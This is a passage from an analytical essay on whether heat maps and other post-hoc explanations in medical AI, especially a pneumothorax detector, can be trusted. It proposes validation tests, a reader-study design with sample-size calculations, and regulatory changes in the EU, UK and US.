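Cinà and colleagues' reply to the charge that people misuse explanations has a similar gap. They compare explanations with p-values, which researchers still use even though many misunderstand them. But a p-value has an agreed definition, so a statistician can tell when someone has calculated or interpreted one wrongly. Heat maps have no such agreed standard, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the lack of objective measures.

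*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on them anyway. The paper cites an experiment as evidence of a practical benefit. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

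That result shows that heat maps can improve appropriate reliance, which is what a manufacturer would need to show. Other experiments, such as those by Jabbour's and Kayser's teams, did not find the same benefit, so a manufacturer can't assume that its own device will have it.

The comparison with human reasons is less persuasive. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring themselves describe a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but really fears it would change his own job. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change his mind. Similarly, a visible lung edge may justify treating this patient, but it would not help the doctor predict what a detector that relies on drains will do for the next patient.

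Cinà and colleagues would allow manufacturers to use explanation methods without prescribing any, but would require them to justify any method they chose. They don't think the field is mature enough for strict requirements. Their policy would at least make a manufacturer say what its heat map is for. But an argument is easier to supply than a test result, and a manufacturer could write a good defence of almost any of the methods that failed the scrambling test.

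### Can explanations find a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Developers might use explanations to look for faults before a device reaches doctors, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did with models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model representative of those in dozens of published studies, made hundreds of variants and tested them on thousands of images. The models performed worse on new datasets. The researchers then used explanation methods to look for shortcuts the models had learned, and concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

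Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They planted shortcuts, for example by adding a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to other images. They classed a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of those images switched to the pre-puberty class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

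They then compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two images are identical. If a network relies on the tag, its ideal heat map highlights only the tag.

| Method | Network relies on the tag: similarity to the ideal map | Normal network, tag in the image: similarity to the same ideal map | No tag in the image: similarity between the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
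| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network ignored it. An auditor who sees the tag highlighted therefore has reason to investigate but can't conclude that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed a third kind of planted shortcut, a slight blur in the background.

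The last column represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce rather different maps for the two networks. But the auditor usually has no normal version of the network to compare with. Even if she had one, differences between the maps might not indicate a shortcut, because heat maps also vary when a developer trains the same network twice, as Arun and colleagues found. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well explanation methods separate models with a shortcut from models without one, and concludes that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

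Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that classified dog breeds. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median answer for a faulty model was 4 without explanations, and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation when participants did not know what shortcut to look for. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. When participants knew about the possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 for only one kind of explanation, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names in advance.

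The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because DeGrave and colleagues suspected a problem before they began. According to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, they reasoned that data on a new disease were so scarce that models might learn to recognise datasets instead of the disease. This could happen if, for example, all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others from another. The drop in performance then supported their suspicion. They knew what kind of fault to look for, though not which image features were responsible, whereas Adebayo's uninformed participants knew neither.

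Explanations seem to help experts locate a fault they already suspect, but to be much less useful for detecting faults they don't. The chest drain is easier to detect than the fault in Adebayo's hardest case, because an auditor would see drains in most of the pneumothorax images. In either case, the convincing evidence comes from changing the image. Adebayo and colleagues established which networks relied on the tag by adding it to images, not by looking at an explanation map.

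### Where the sides agree, and what patients are owed

Hardly anyone disputes that developers can use explanations to audit their models. Babic and colleagues exempt researchers who use explanations to generate hypotheses or improve a system, because those researchers can test the ideas afterwards. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Ghassemi supports using explanations to audit and monitor models for flaws and bias. Even Rudin writes that an explanation would have exposed a network that relied on the word "portable" on X-rays, although Adebayo's results suggest that this claim is too confident. All of them also want evidence of performance. Neither the critics nor Cinà and colleagues think that regulators should now require a post-hoc explanation for every medical device.

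DeGrave and colleagues come closest to wanting regulators to require explanations, but a developer could meet their demand by auditing the device before it goes on sale, without showing doctors any heat maps. The AI Act's duties on interpretation apply to the hospital's use of the device, which is what the researchers disagree about most.

Much of that disagreement is empirical. Experiments could show how much accuracy an interpretable X-ray model loses, whether clinicians catch more of its errors, and how often auditors with explanations find planted shortcuts that auditors without them miss. The results may differ between devices, so one side could be right about heart-risk scores and the other about chest X-rays.

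Experiments can't show whether patients are owed reasons as well as good results. Babic and colleagues generally put performance first, but they make an exception for an AI system that allocates scarce dialysis machines. For the sake of a fair procedure, they would accept an interpretable model there even if it were less accurate, because a patient passed over for someone else should be able to know the rule. The AI Act makes a roughly similar distinction, since its right to an explanation covers emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis.

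Patients may want accuracy most from a diagnosis, since they aren't competing with one another for it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mention a study with citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. But a patient choosing between a chest drain and waiting can't weigh the advice properly if her doctor doesn't know what it is based on. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* connects explanations with this kind of informed choice, but finds the available methods somewhat unsatisfactory. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who has read the X-ray herself can give the patient her own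 medical reasons, but nobody can do this when the system acts autonomously.

Even if patients have a right to know why the device produced its result, an untested heat map does not satisfy that right, because the explanation the doctor gives them may be false.

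## What validation should regulators require of an explanation?

Device regulation requires evidence that matches the manufacturer's claims. This requirement fails for explanations because a manufacturer can display a heat map without claiming anything about it. One more rule would close this gap. Any explanation shown next to a diagnosis would count as a claim, and the manufacturer would have to state what it is claiming. The resulting scheme combines ordinary device rules with tests that researchers have already tried, but no regulator has adopted it.

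The manufacturer of a pneumothorax detector could claim that its heat map shows which parts of the image the model used, that it shows where the disease is, or that it helps clinicians catch errors. Each claim needs its own evidence. The claim should appear on screen in plain words, for example "This map marks where a pneumothorax may be. It does not show why the software flagged this image." A manufacturer that lists the map as an oversight measure under Article 14 of the AI Act is claiming that the map helps clinicians catch errors, whatever the wording.

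Radiologists may ignore such a label, so the manufacturer should ask perhaps 30 of them what the colours mean. If most say that the colours show the AI's reasons, the manufacturer should have to prove that claim as well or change the display.

### If the map is supposed to show what the model used

The scrambling test, which replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, should come first because it takes little computation and a clear failure rules out the claim. The manufacturer should set the pass rule before running the test and publish it with the result.

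The map should also be repeatable. If shifting the X-ray by a few pixels or adding slight noise barely changes the score, it should barely change the map. Lago and colleagues ran a similar test on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They varied the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images, then drew maps with two methods related to Grad-CAM. The maps changed noticeably although the model's accuracy stayed stable. The dose result is more relevant, because one rotation was 50 degrees, far more than a patient's small movements would cause. Stable accuracy across a set of images doesn't guarantee that the model used the same evidence in each image before and after the change, so some of the differences between maps may have reflected real differences in the evidence it used. A manufacturer should therefore compare maps only for images whose individual scores stayed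 the same. Repeatability alone is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a method that drew the same picture of a lung for every X-ray would be perfectly repeatable.

A planted-signal test is more informative because the manufacturer knows the right answer. It trains copies of its detector on X-rays that contain an artificial marker. For half the copies, the marker appears mostly on images with a pneumothorax, so the network learns to rely on it. For the other half, the marker appears equally often with and without the disease, so it doesn't help the network predict pneumothorax. The manufacturer confirms this by adding the marker to new images and checking whether each copy's scores change. Assessors who don't know which copy is which then try to sort them using only the heat maps.

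The test needs both copies that depend on the marker and copies that ignore it. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, maps highlighted a hospital tag even when the network ignored it, so a test that used only tag-dependent networks would have passed them. The test also needs enough copies to estimate the assessors' success rate precisely. If they correctly identify 18 of 20 marker-dependent copies, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 68% to 99%. The markers should resemble plausible shortcuts, such as an inserted tube or a faint blur, because a method that reveals a bright square may miss a tube.

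This test evaluates the method on copies, so the finished detector needs a separate check. The manufacturer can paint out the drains in several hundred X-rays and compare each fall in the score with how much colour the original map placed on the drain. If the scores fall sharply but the maps rarely highlight the drains, the maps have missed something the detector depends on. Even a map that passes every test should carry only a modest label, such as "tends to highlight features that affect the score".

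### If the map is supposed to show where the disease is

A map with this claim should meet the standard for any detector. The manufacturer should test it on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, compare it with outlines drawn by several radiologists, and report results separately for patients without a drain. The map should match the radiologists' outlines clearly better than a fixed average outline does, and almost as well as the radiologists match one another. Any mark on a healthy lung is wrong, so the manufacturer should also report how often the map marks healthy lungs.

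Synthetic images can help early in validation because the exact position of the lesion is known. In the mammography experiment, Lago and colleagues found that Ablation CAM matched the true lesions significantly better than the other method, Eigen CAM. This is a good reason to drop Eigen CAM for that purpose, but it is not enough to approve Ablation CAM for use on real patients.

The scrambling test has no place here, because accurate marks are useful even if they have nothing to do with the flag.

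### A reader study for the pneumothorax detector

If the manufacturer claims that the map helps clinicians catch errors, it has to test that claim with clinicians. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task (2022)* distinguishes faithfulness, which clinicians need to learn how the AI works, from plausibility, which they need to judge whether a particular decision may be wrong. Before paying for a full study, the manufacturer can ask radiologists to rate the maps' plausibility. If they rate maps for incorrect flags as highly as maps for correct ones, the maps are unlikely to help clinicians catch errors.

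The study needs four conditions: no AI, AI alone, AI with the genuine map, and AI with a sham map. A good sham is the genuine map from a different patient with the same AI output, because it looks real but was not generated from the X-ray on the screen. For a written rationale, the sham could be the text for another patient.

A radiologist who noticed that some maps were nonsense might start to distrust the genuine ones, so no participant should see both kinds. The manufacturer can randomly assign radiologists to two groups. Everyone reads one set of X-rays without AI and another with the AI's output but no map. For a third set, one group also gets genuine maps and the other gets sham maps. The order of the conditions varies between radiologists. Which set is used for each condition also varies, so that no condition gets easier X-rays than another. Nobody reads the same X-ray twice.

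Each set contains 60 X-rays, and the AI is wrong on 15 of them. The errors should include false flags and missed pneumothoraces, with some patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax and some who have a pneumothorax but no drain. The manufacturer must report two main endpoints separately: the share of AI errors that radiologists correct, and the share of correct AI outputs that they override.

Suppose radiologists correct 40% of the errors with AI alone, and the manufacturer hopes that the map raises this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readings of wrong outputs in each condition is

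$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5\,]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 385.$$

This assumes that every reading is independent, which is false when each radiologist reads 15 of these cases per condition. A cautious radiologist will tend to catch many of the errors and a trusting one few, so the fifteenth reading by the same person adds less information than a reading by somebody new. To allow for this, we multiply $n$ by a design effect:

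$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho - m\eta.$$

Here $m$ is the number of wrong outputs each radiologist reads per condition, $\rho$ is the correlation between two readings by the same radiologist in the same condition, and $\eta$ is the correlation between two readings by the same radiologist in different conditions. $\eta$ is zero if different radiologists read in each condition. If the same radiologists read in both, the last term reduces the number needed, because each radiologist is compared with herself. The table assumes $\rho = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.07$. With these values, radiologists' individual correction rates would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which seems realistic given the differences Dratsch and colleagues found between experience levels.

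| Assumption | Design effect | Readings of wrong outputs per condition | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings independent (wrong) | 1.00 | 385 | 26 |
| Different radiologists in each condition | 2.40 | 924 | 62 per condition |
| Same radiologists in both conditions | 1.35 | 520 | 35 |

Comparing the genuine map with AI alone therefore requires 35 radiologists, and the sham group needs another 35. The comparison between genuine and sham maps is less sensitive because different radiologists see each type. With 35 in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points, but not one of 10.

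These numbers depend on guesses that a pilot study should replace. The formula also treats the 45 wrong outputs as the only ones of interest. If the map helps with some kinds of error and hurts with others, a different set of 45 could give a different result. The real analysis should therefore use a statistical model that allows for variation between X-rays as well as between radiologists, which would probably require more X-rays and more radiologists.

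The second endpoint, wrong overrides, is harder to test. If radiologists wrongly override 5% of correct outputs with AI alone, the study, with 45 correct outputs per radiologist and condition, could rule out an increase of more than about 3.3 points. That margin is too wide because in a hospital the AI is usually right. If it is wrong on 50 of 1,000 X-rays, a ten-point improvement in the share of errors caught catches five more errors, but an increase in wrong overrides of only half a point creates about five new ones. Ruling out an increase that small would take roughly forty times as many readings. A study of feasible size can therefore show that the map helps radiologists catch the AI's errors, but not that it reduces mistakes overall. The manufacturer should state, before it sees the results, how it weighs a missed pneumothorax against a false alarm.

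If genuine and sham maps help equally, perhaps any picture that made radiologists pause would help as much. The condition without AI shows whether the map makes up for the errors the AI causes. For example, radiologists might get 70% of these difficult cases right alone, 40% with the AI, and 50% with the AI and the map. The map would then help, but radiologists would still do worse than they would without the AI.

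An error rate of 25% may make radiologists unusually alert. At a more realistic 5%, however, each radiologist would have to read 900 X-rays to see 45 errors, which would take ten hours at 40 seconds per X-ray. The remaining uncertainty is a reason to continue the evaluation after approval.

### What the existing proposals would catch

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each explanation of a model for tabular data come with a card stating what the user may and may not conclude from it. In the paper's medical example, a doctor uses a model that predicts chronic heart disease, and the SHAP value for her 43-year-old patient's age is −0.22. On a plot of many patients, the SHAP values for age rise with age, so she might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at 53. For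 one patient in the paper, that conclusion would be wrong, because the predicted risk falls with age even though the plot rises. Changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

To make the card, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each while keeping everything else fixed, and draws the largest and smallest effects on the prediction as dotted lines around the plot. The doctor can read the approximate effect of age from the plot if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. Günther and colleagues also prove that if each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature, with a leftover variance of at most $\varepsilon$, then a sum of separate functions matches the model near this patient with a mean squared error of at most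 $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows, and with ten features the bound is $100\varepsilon$.

A card for a counterfactual describes when its advice holds. In the loan example, the advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks. It still holds if the applicant saves more, but not if she opens a checking account. The card thus fixes a weakness of ordinary counterfactuals, which give no information about similar cases.

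Such a card would expose an unstable or misleading explanation in heart-risk software, but not a model that consistently relies on an irrelevant feature. In that case the card would look normal, and the doctor would have to notice the problem herself. The cards are for tabular data, so they would not help in the chest drain case. Nobody has yet tested whether they reduce misinterpretation.

Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help providers meet Article 13, because they describe what the system can do and where its explanations stop being reliable. They expect providers to rely heavily on harmonised standards, so the cards would probably matter most if a standard adopted them. The cards are legally attractive mainly because they move responsibility from the user to the provider, who has access to the model and can run the checks. But under the reading of Article 14 that requires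 providers to show that overseers can interpret the output correctly, a card could help but would not prove this, because someone would still have to test whether doctors understand the dotted lines.

Sovrano and colleagues score ten explanation methods against the AI Act. They rate each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether it omits important features and whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly. They then weight each property according to their reading of each legal provision, using 1 for mandatory, 0.75 for preferable and 0.5 for partial. For Articles 13 and 14, SHAP scores 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.80 for robustness. Its average of 0.84 is the highest of the ten, while LIME's, calculated the same way, is 0.30.

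These scores are expert opinions about methods, not measurements of a device. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They state that the scores are not proof of compliance. They also show that the ranking stays the same when the legal weights change by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights. They give SHAP the maximum rating for identifying the features that influence the output. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP was close to guessing at almost exactly this task, while LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. A manufacturer could use the scores to shortlist methods, but a notified body that accepted a score of 0.84 as evidence would learn nothing about the product. The scores also don't cover Grad-CAM.

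Published guidelines mostly list what to report. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, calls for evaluating explanations quantitatively and involving clinicians from the design phase onwards. It suggests, for example, measuring how quickly the model's output changes as software removes the most highlighted parts of the image. This could detect a map that highlights irrelevant regions, but it has the same weakness as other tests that hide parts of an image.

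Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) list 14 items for evaluating explanations in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. The manufacturer states the purpose of the explanations, clinicians rate their relevance, coherence and usefulness for action on four-point scales, and developers report measures such as consistency between methods. To estimate confidence, developers might repeatedly resample 70% of the data and report how much the feature ranking varies. Another item is a comparison of the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions, which might well expose a reliance on drains if drains were recorded as a feature.

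For images, however, the checklist measures an explanation's "correctness" by its overlap with the known diseased region, so a map that faithfully shows a detector relying on drains would score as incorrect. Brankovic and colleagues also advise developers to show end users only highly relevant, actionable variables. Their example of a variable that isn't actionable is length of stay in hospital, which predicts deterioration but gives clinicians nothing to act on. If the model depends heavily on length of stay, hiding it makes the explanation simpler but less faithful. None of the 14 items requires the scrambling test or a comparison of clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that the checklist still needs prospective validation, and that no validated instrument yet captures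 both an explanation's fidelity and its clinical relevance.

### What the UK regulator learned in its sandbox

In the AI Airlock, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and companies test real products together to find gaps in the rules. One pilot product, OncoFlow, extracts facts from cancer patients' records and matches them to treatment guidelines. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the company used SHAP and LIME to show which parts of the clinical text influenced the output, and surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting recommendations without it.

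The survey shows that clinicians want explanations, but the report describes no test of whether the SHAP and LIME results were faithful, and no comparison of how many errors clinicians caught with and without them. OncoFlow's most useful explanation may be a simpler one. The software retrieves passages from the guidelines and quotes them with its suggestion, so a doctor can check whether they support the treatment without knowing how the model works. This helps only if the software retrieves the right passages. The best version found the relevant passages in two sets of guidelines with 92% accuracy.

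At a workshop in March 2025, experts from the health service, industry and universities discussed the case. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, they pointed out that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining, and called for careful tests of explanation tools with end users. They also wanted a standard template for explainability statements, which describe in plain language how a product works. A template would make products easier to compare but would not show whether a statement was true. Participants saw agreement between several explanation methods as a possible sign of reliability, although methods can share errors.

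The MHRA concluded that the UK's 2002 device regulations do not address explainability and that the relevant standards contain no specific expectations for different users. It recommended guidance that accounts for the clinical question, the risk and the time available. Such guidance would help manufacturers choose an explanation, but the recommendations include no test of faithfulness and no pass mark.

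### After approval

Each time it retrains the model, the manufacturer should repeat the scrambling, repeatability and localisation tests on a fixed set of images. It should also repeat the painting-out test if it claims the map shows what the model used. It should repeat the reader study only if the results fall outside limits set in advance or the display changes. These limits would fit well in a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer agrees with the regulator how it will test future updates. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends guidance on such plans and warns that a statistically significant change is not always clinically important.

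Hospitals should log each AI output, whether the map was visible, the radiologist's decision and, where possible, the diagnosis that later evidence confirmed. Confirmed diagnoses are needed to interpret changes in how often clinicians agree with AI, which another Airlock product, the FAMOS dashboard, monitors. The company tried the dashboard with chest X-ray software at two hospital sites. In Glasgow, where four trainees read at irregular hours, agreement with the AI rose over time. In Leeds, where three of the four readers were radiographers with more than ten years' experience and everyone worked normal hours, it stayed roughly level. MHRA treats the Glasgow pattern as a sign of over-reliance. That may be right, but the trainees could also have been improving, and only the true diagnoses could show whether they were. The analysis was interim, and the project found no agreed threshold at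 which such a trend should trigger action.

The later MHRA report also suggests monitoring how long clinicians spend reviewing an output and how heavily they edit it. It describes human oversight as changing over a device's life, because users tend to check a reliable product less. A reader study done before launch cannot detect that decline.

Logging would be far more powerful if the software hid the map at random. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year and the AI is wrong on 5% of them. If the map is hidden for half, the hospital collects about 500 wrong outputs with the map and 500 without it. With 20 radiologists and the same correlations as before, the comparison needs about 635 in each group. Two such hospitals could complete it within a year if they identified two thirds of the errors. This proposal is again a synthesis and would probably need ethical approval, but hospitals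 can already switch the map off for everyone. It would also avoid the artificial error rate, since radiologists would be doing their normal work.

When an explanation fails one of these tests, the manufacturer should withdraw the corresponding claim. A map that fails may still be acceptable under a new label if it locates disease well. If the map supports none of the three claims, or if clinicians catch fewer errors with it than without it, the manufacturer should remove it and tell hospitals why. A warning in the instructions is not enough, because clinicians would still see the colours on the screen.

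### Objections

Nobody ordinarily knows the model's true reasons, but planted signals create cases in which the answer is known and an explanation can be checked against it. Laboratories similarly check an analyser with samples of known concentration before using it on patients' blood. However, potassium in a control sample is the same substance as potassium in a patient, whereas a planted marker may be easier to reveal than a natural shortcut. A pass therefore supports only a limited claim about similar signals. A failure is more conclusive, because a method that can't reveal an obvious marker is unlikely to reveal a subtle one.

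Cost is a serious objection because most firms in the industry are small. In the reader study, 70 radiologists would each read 180 X-rays, which would take about 140 hours in total at 40 seconds per image. At an assumed €200 an hour, their time would cost €28,000, and recruiting them, establishing the true diagnoses and analysing the results could easily cost more than that. But only a firm that claims its map helps clinicians catch errors would have to run this study. The scrambling and repeatability tests need little beyond computing time. A standards body or a group of firms could also share test images and planted markers, although each firm would still have to run the tests on its own product.

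Strict tests may also lead firms to drop explanations. That is a good result if the explanation was misleading. The greater danger is that a firm drops a useful explanation and relies instead on an untested paragraph about automation bias in the instructions. Regulators can prevent this by applying the same standard to any means of oversight a manufacturer offers. A firm that relies on warnings, uncertainty scores or an instruction to read the X-ray first should also have to show that clinicians catch errors when using them.

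### Who would check, and which rules would have to change

In the EU, the notified body would assess the evidence as part of the ordinary conformity assessment. It should see the study protocol before the manufacturer has any results. For the planted-signal test, it could choose the markers after the manufacturer has fixed its explanation method, so that nobody can tune the method to the test. Few notified bodies are likely to have staff for this, so an independent laboratory could do it for several of them. In its work on AI for pathology, the MHRA found that a benchmarking dataset should be independent of the manufacturer's development process, but left open who would be accountable for it.

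Validation results should be public. Lago and colleagues propose a card for each explanation feature that states its method, intended users and task, known failures, and test results. The card describes the feature as a whole, unlike the cards for individual SHAP explanations, so a hospital could use it to compare two detectors before buying either.

Much of this needs no legislation in the EU:

| Change | What it would take |
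|---|---|
| Treat an explanation beside a diagnosis as a feature that needs its own evidence | Revised MDCG guidance |
| Define test methods and a reporting format for each claim | A harmonised standard |
| Specify how hospitals should log overrides | Guidance while Article 26 applies to them, new law if medical devices leave the main part of the AI Act |
| Publish test results for ordinary diagnostic software | New law, because the duty to publish a summary covers only implants and class III devices |
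| Require every explanation to pass a reader study | New law, and probably a mistake, since some explanations make no claim about clinicians' decisions |

Guidance would be quickest to issue, but a standard would carry more weight, as long as it required explanations to be tested and not just provided.

The US FDA could start by defining the "appropriate testing" that its draft guidance recommends. To make a test binding, it could add the test to the special controls for a type of device, which every product of that type must meet. Its reviewers already assess reader studies, so they could ask for these to include a condition in which readers use the AI without the map.

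The UK has not yet decided what validation to require. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations in September, and a government response is to follow. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, the recommendations include continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. Monitoring could cover explanations as easily as flags if the regulator required manufacturers to record when the explanatory map was on the screen.
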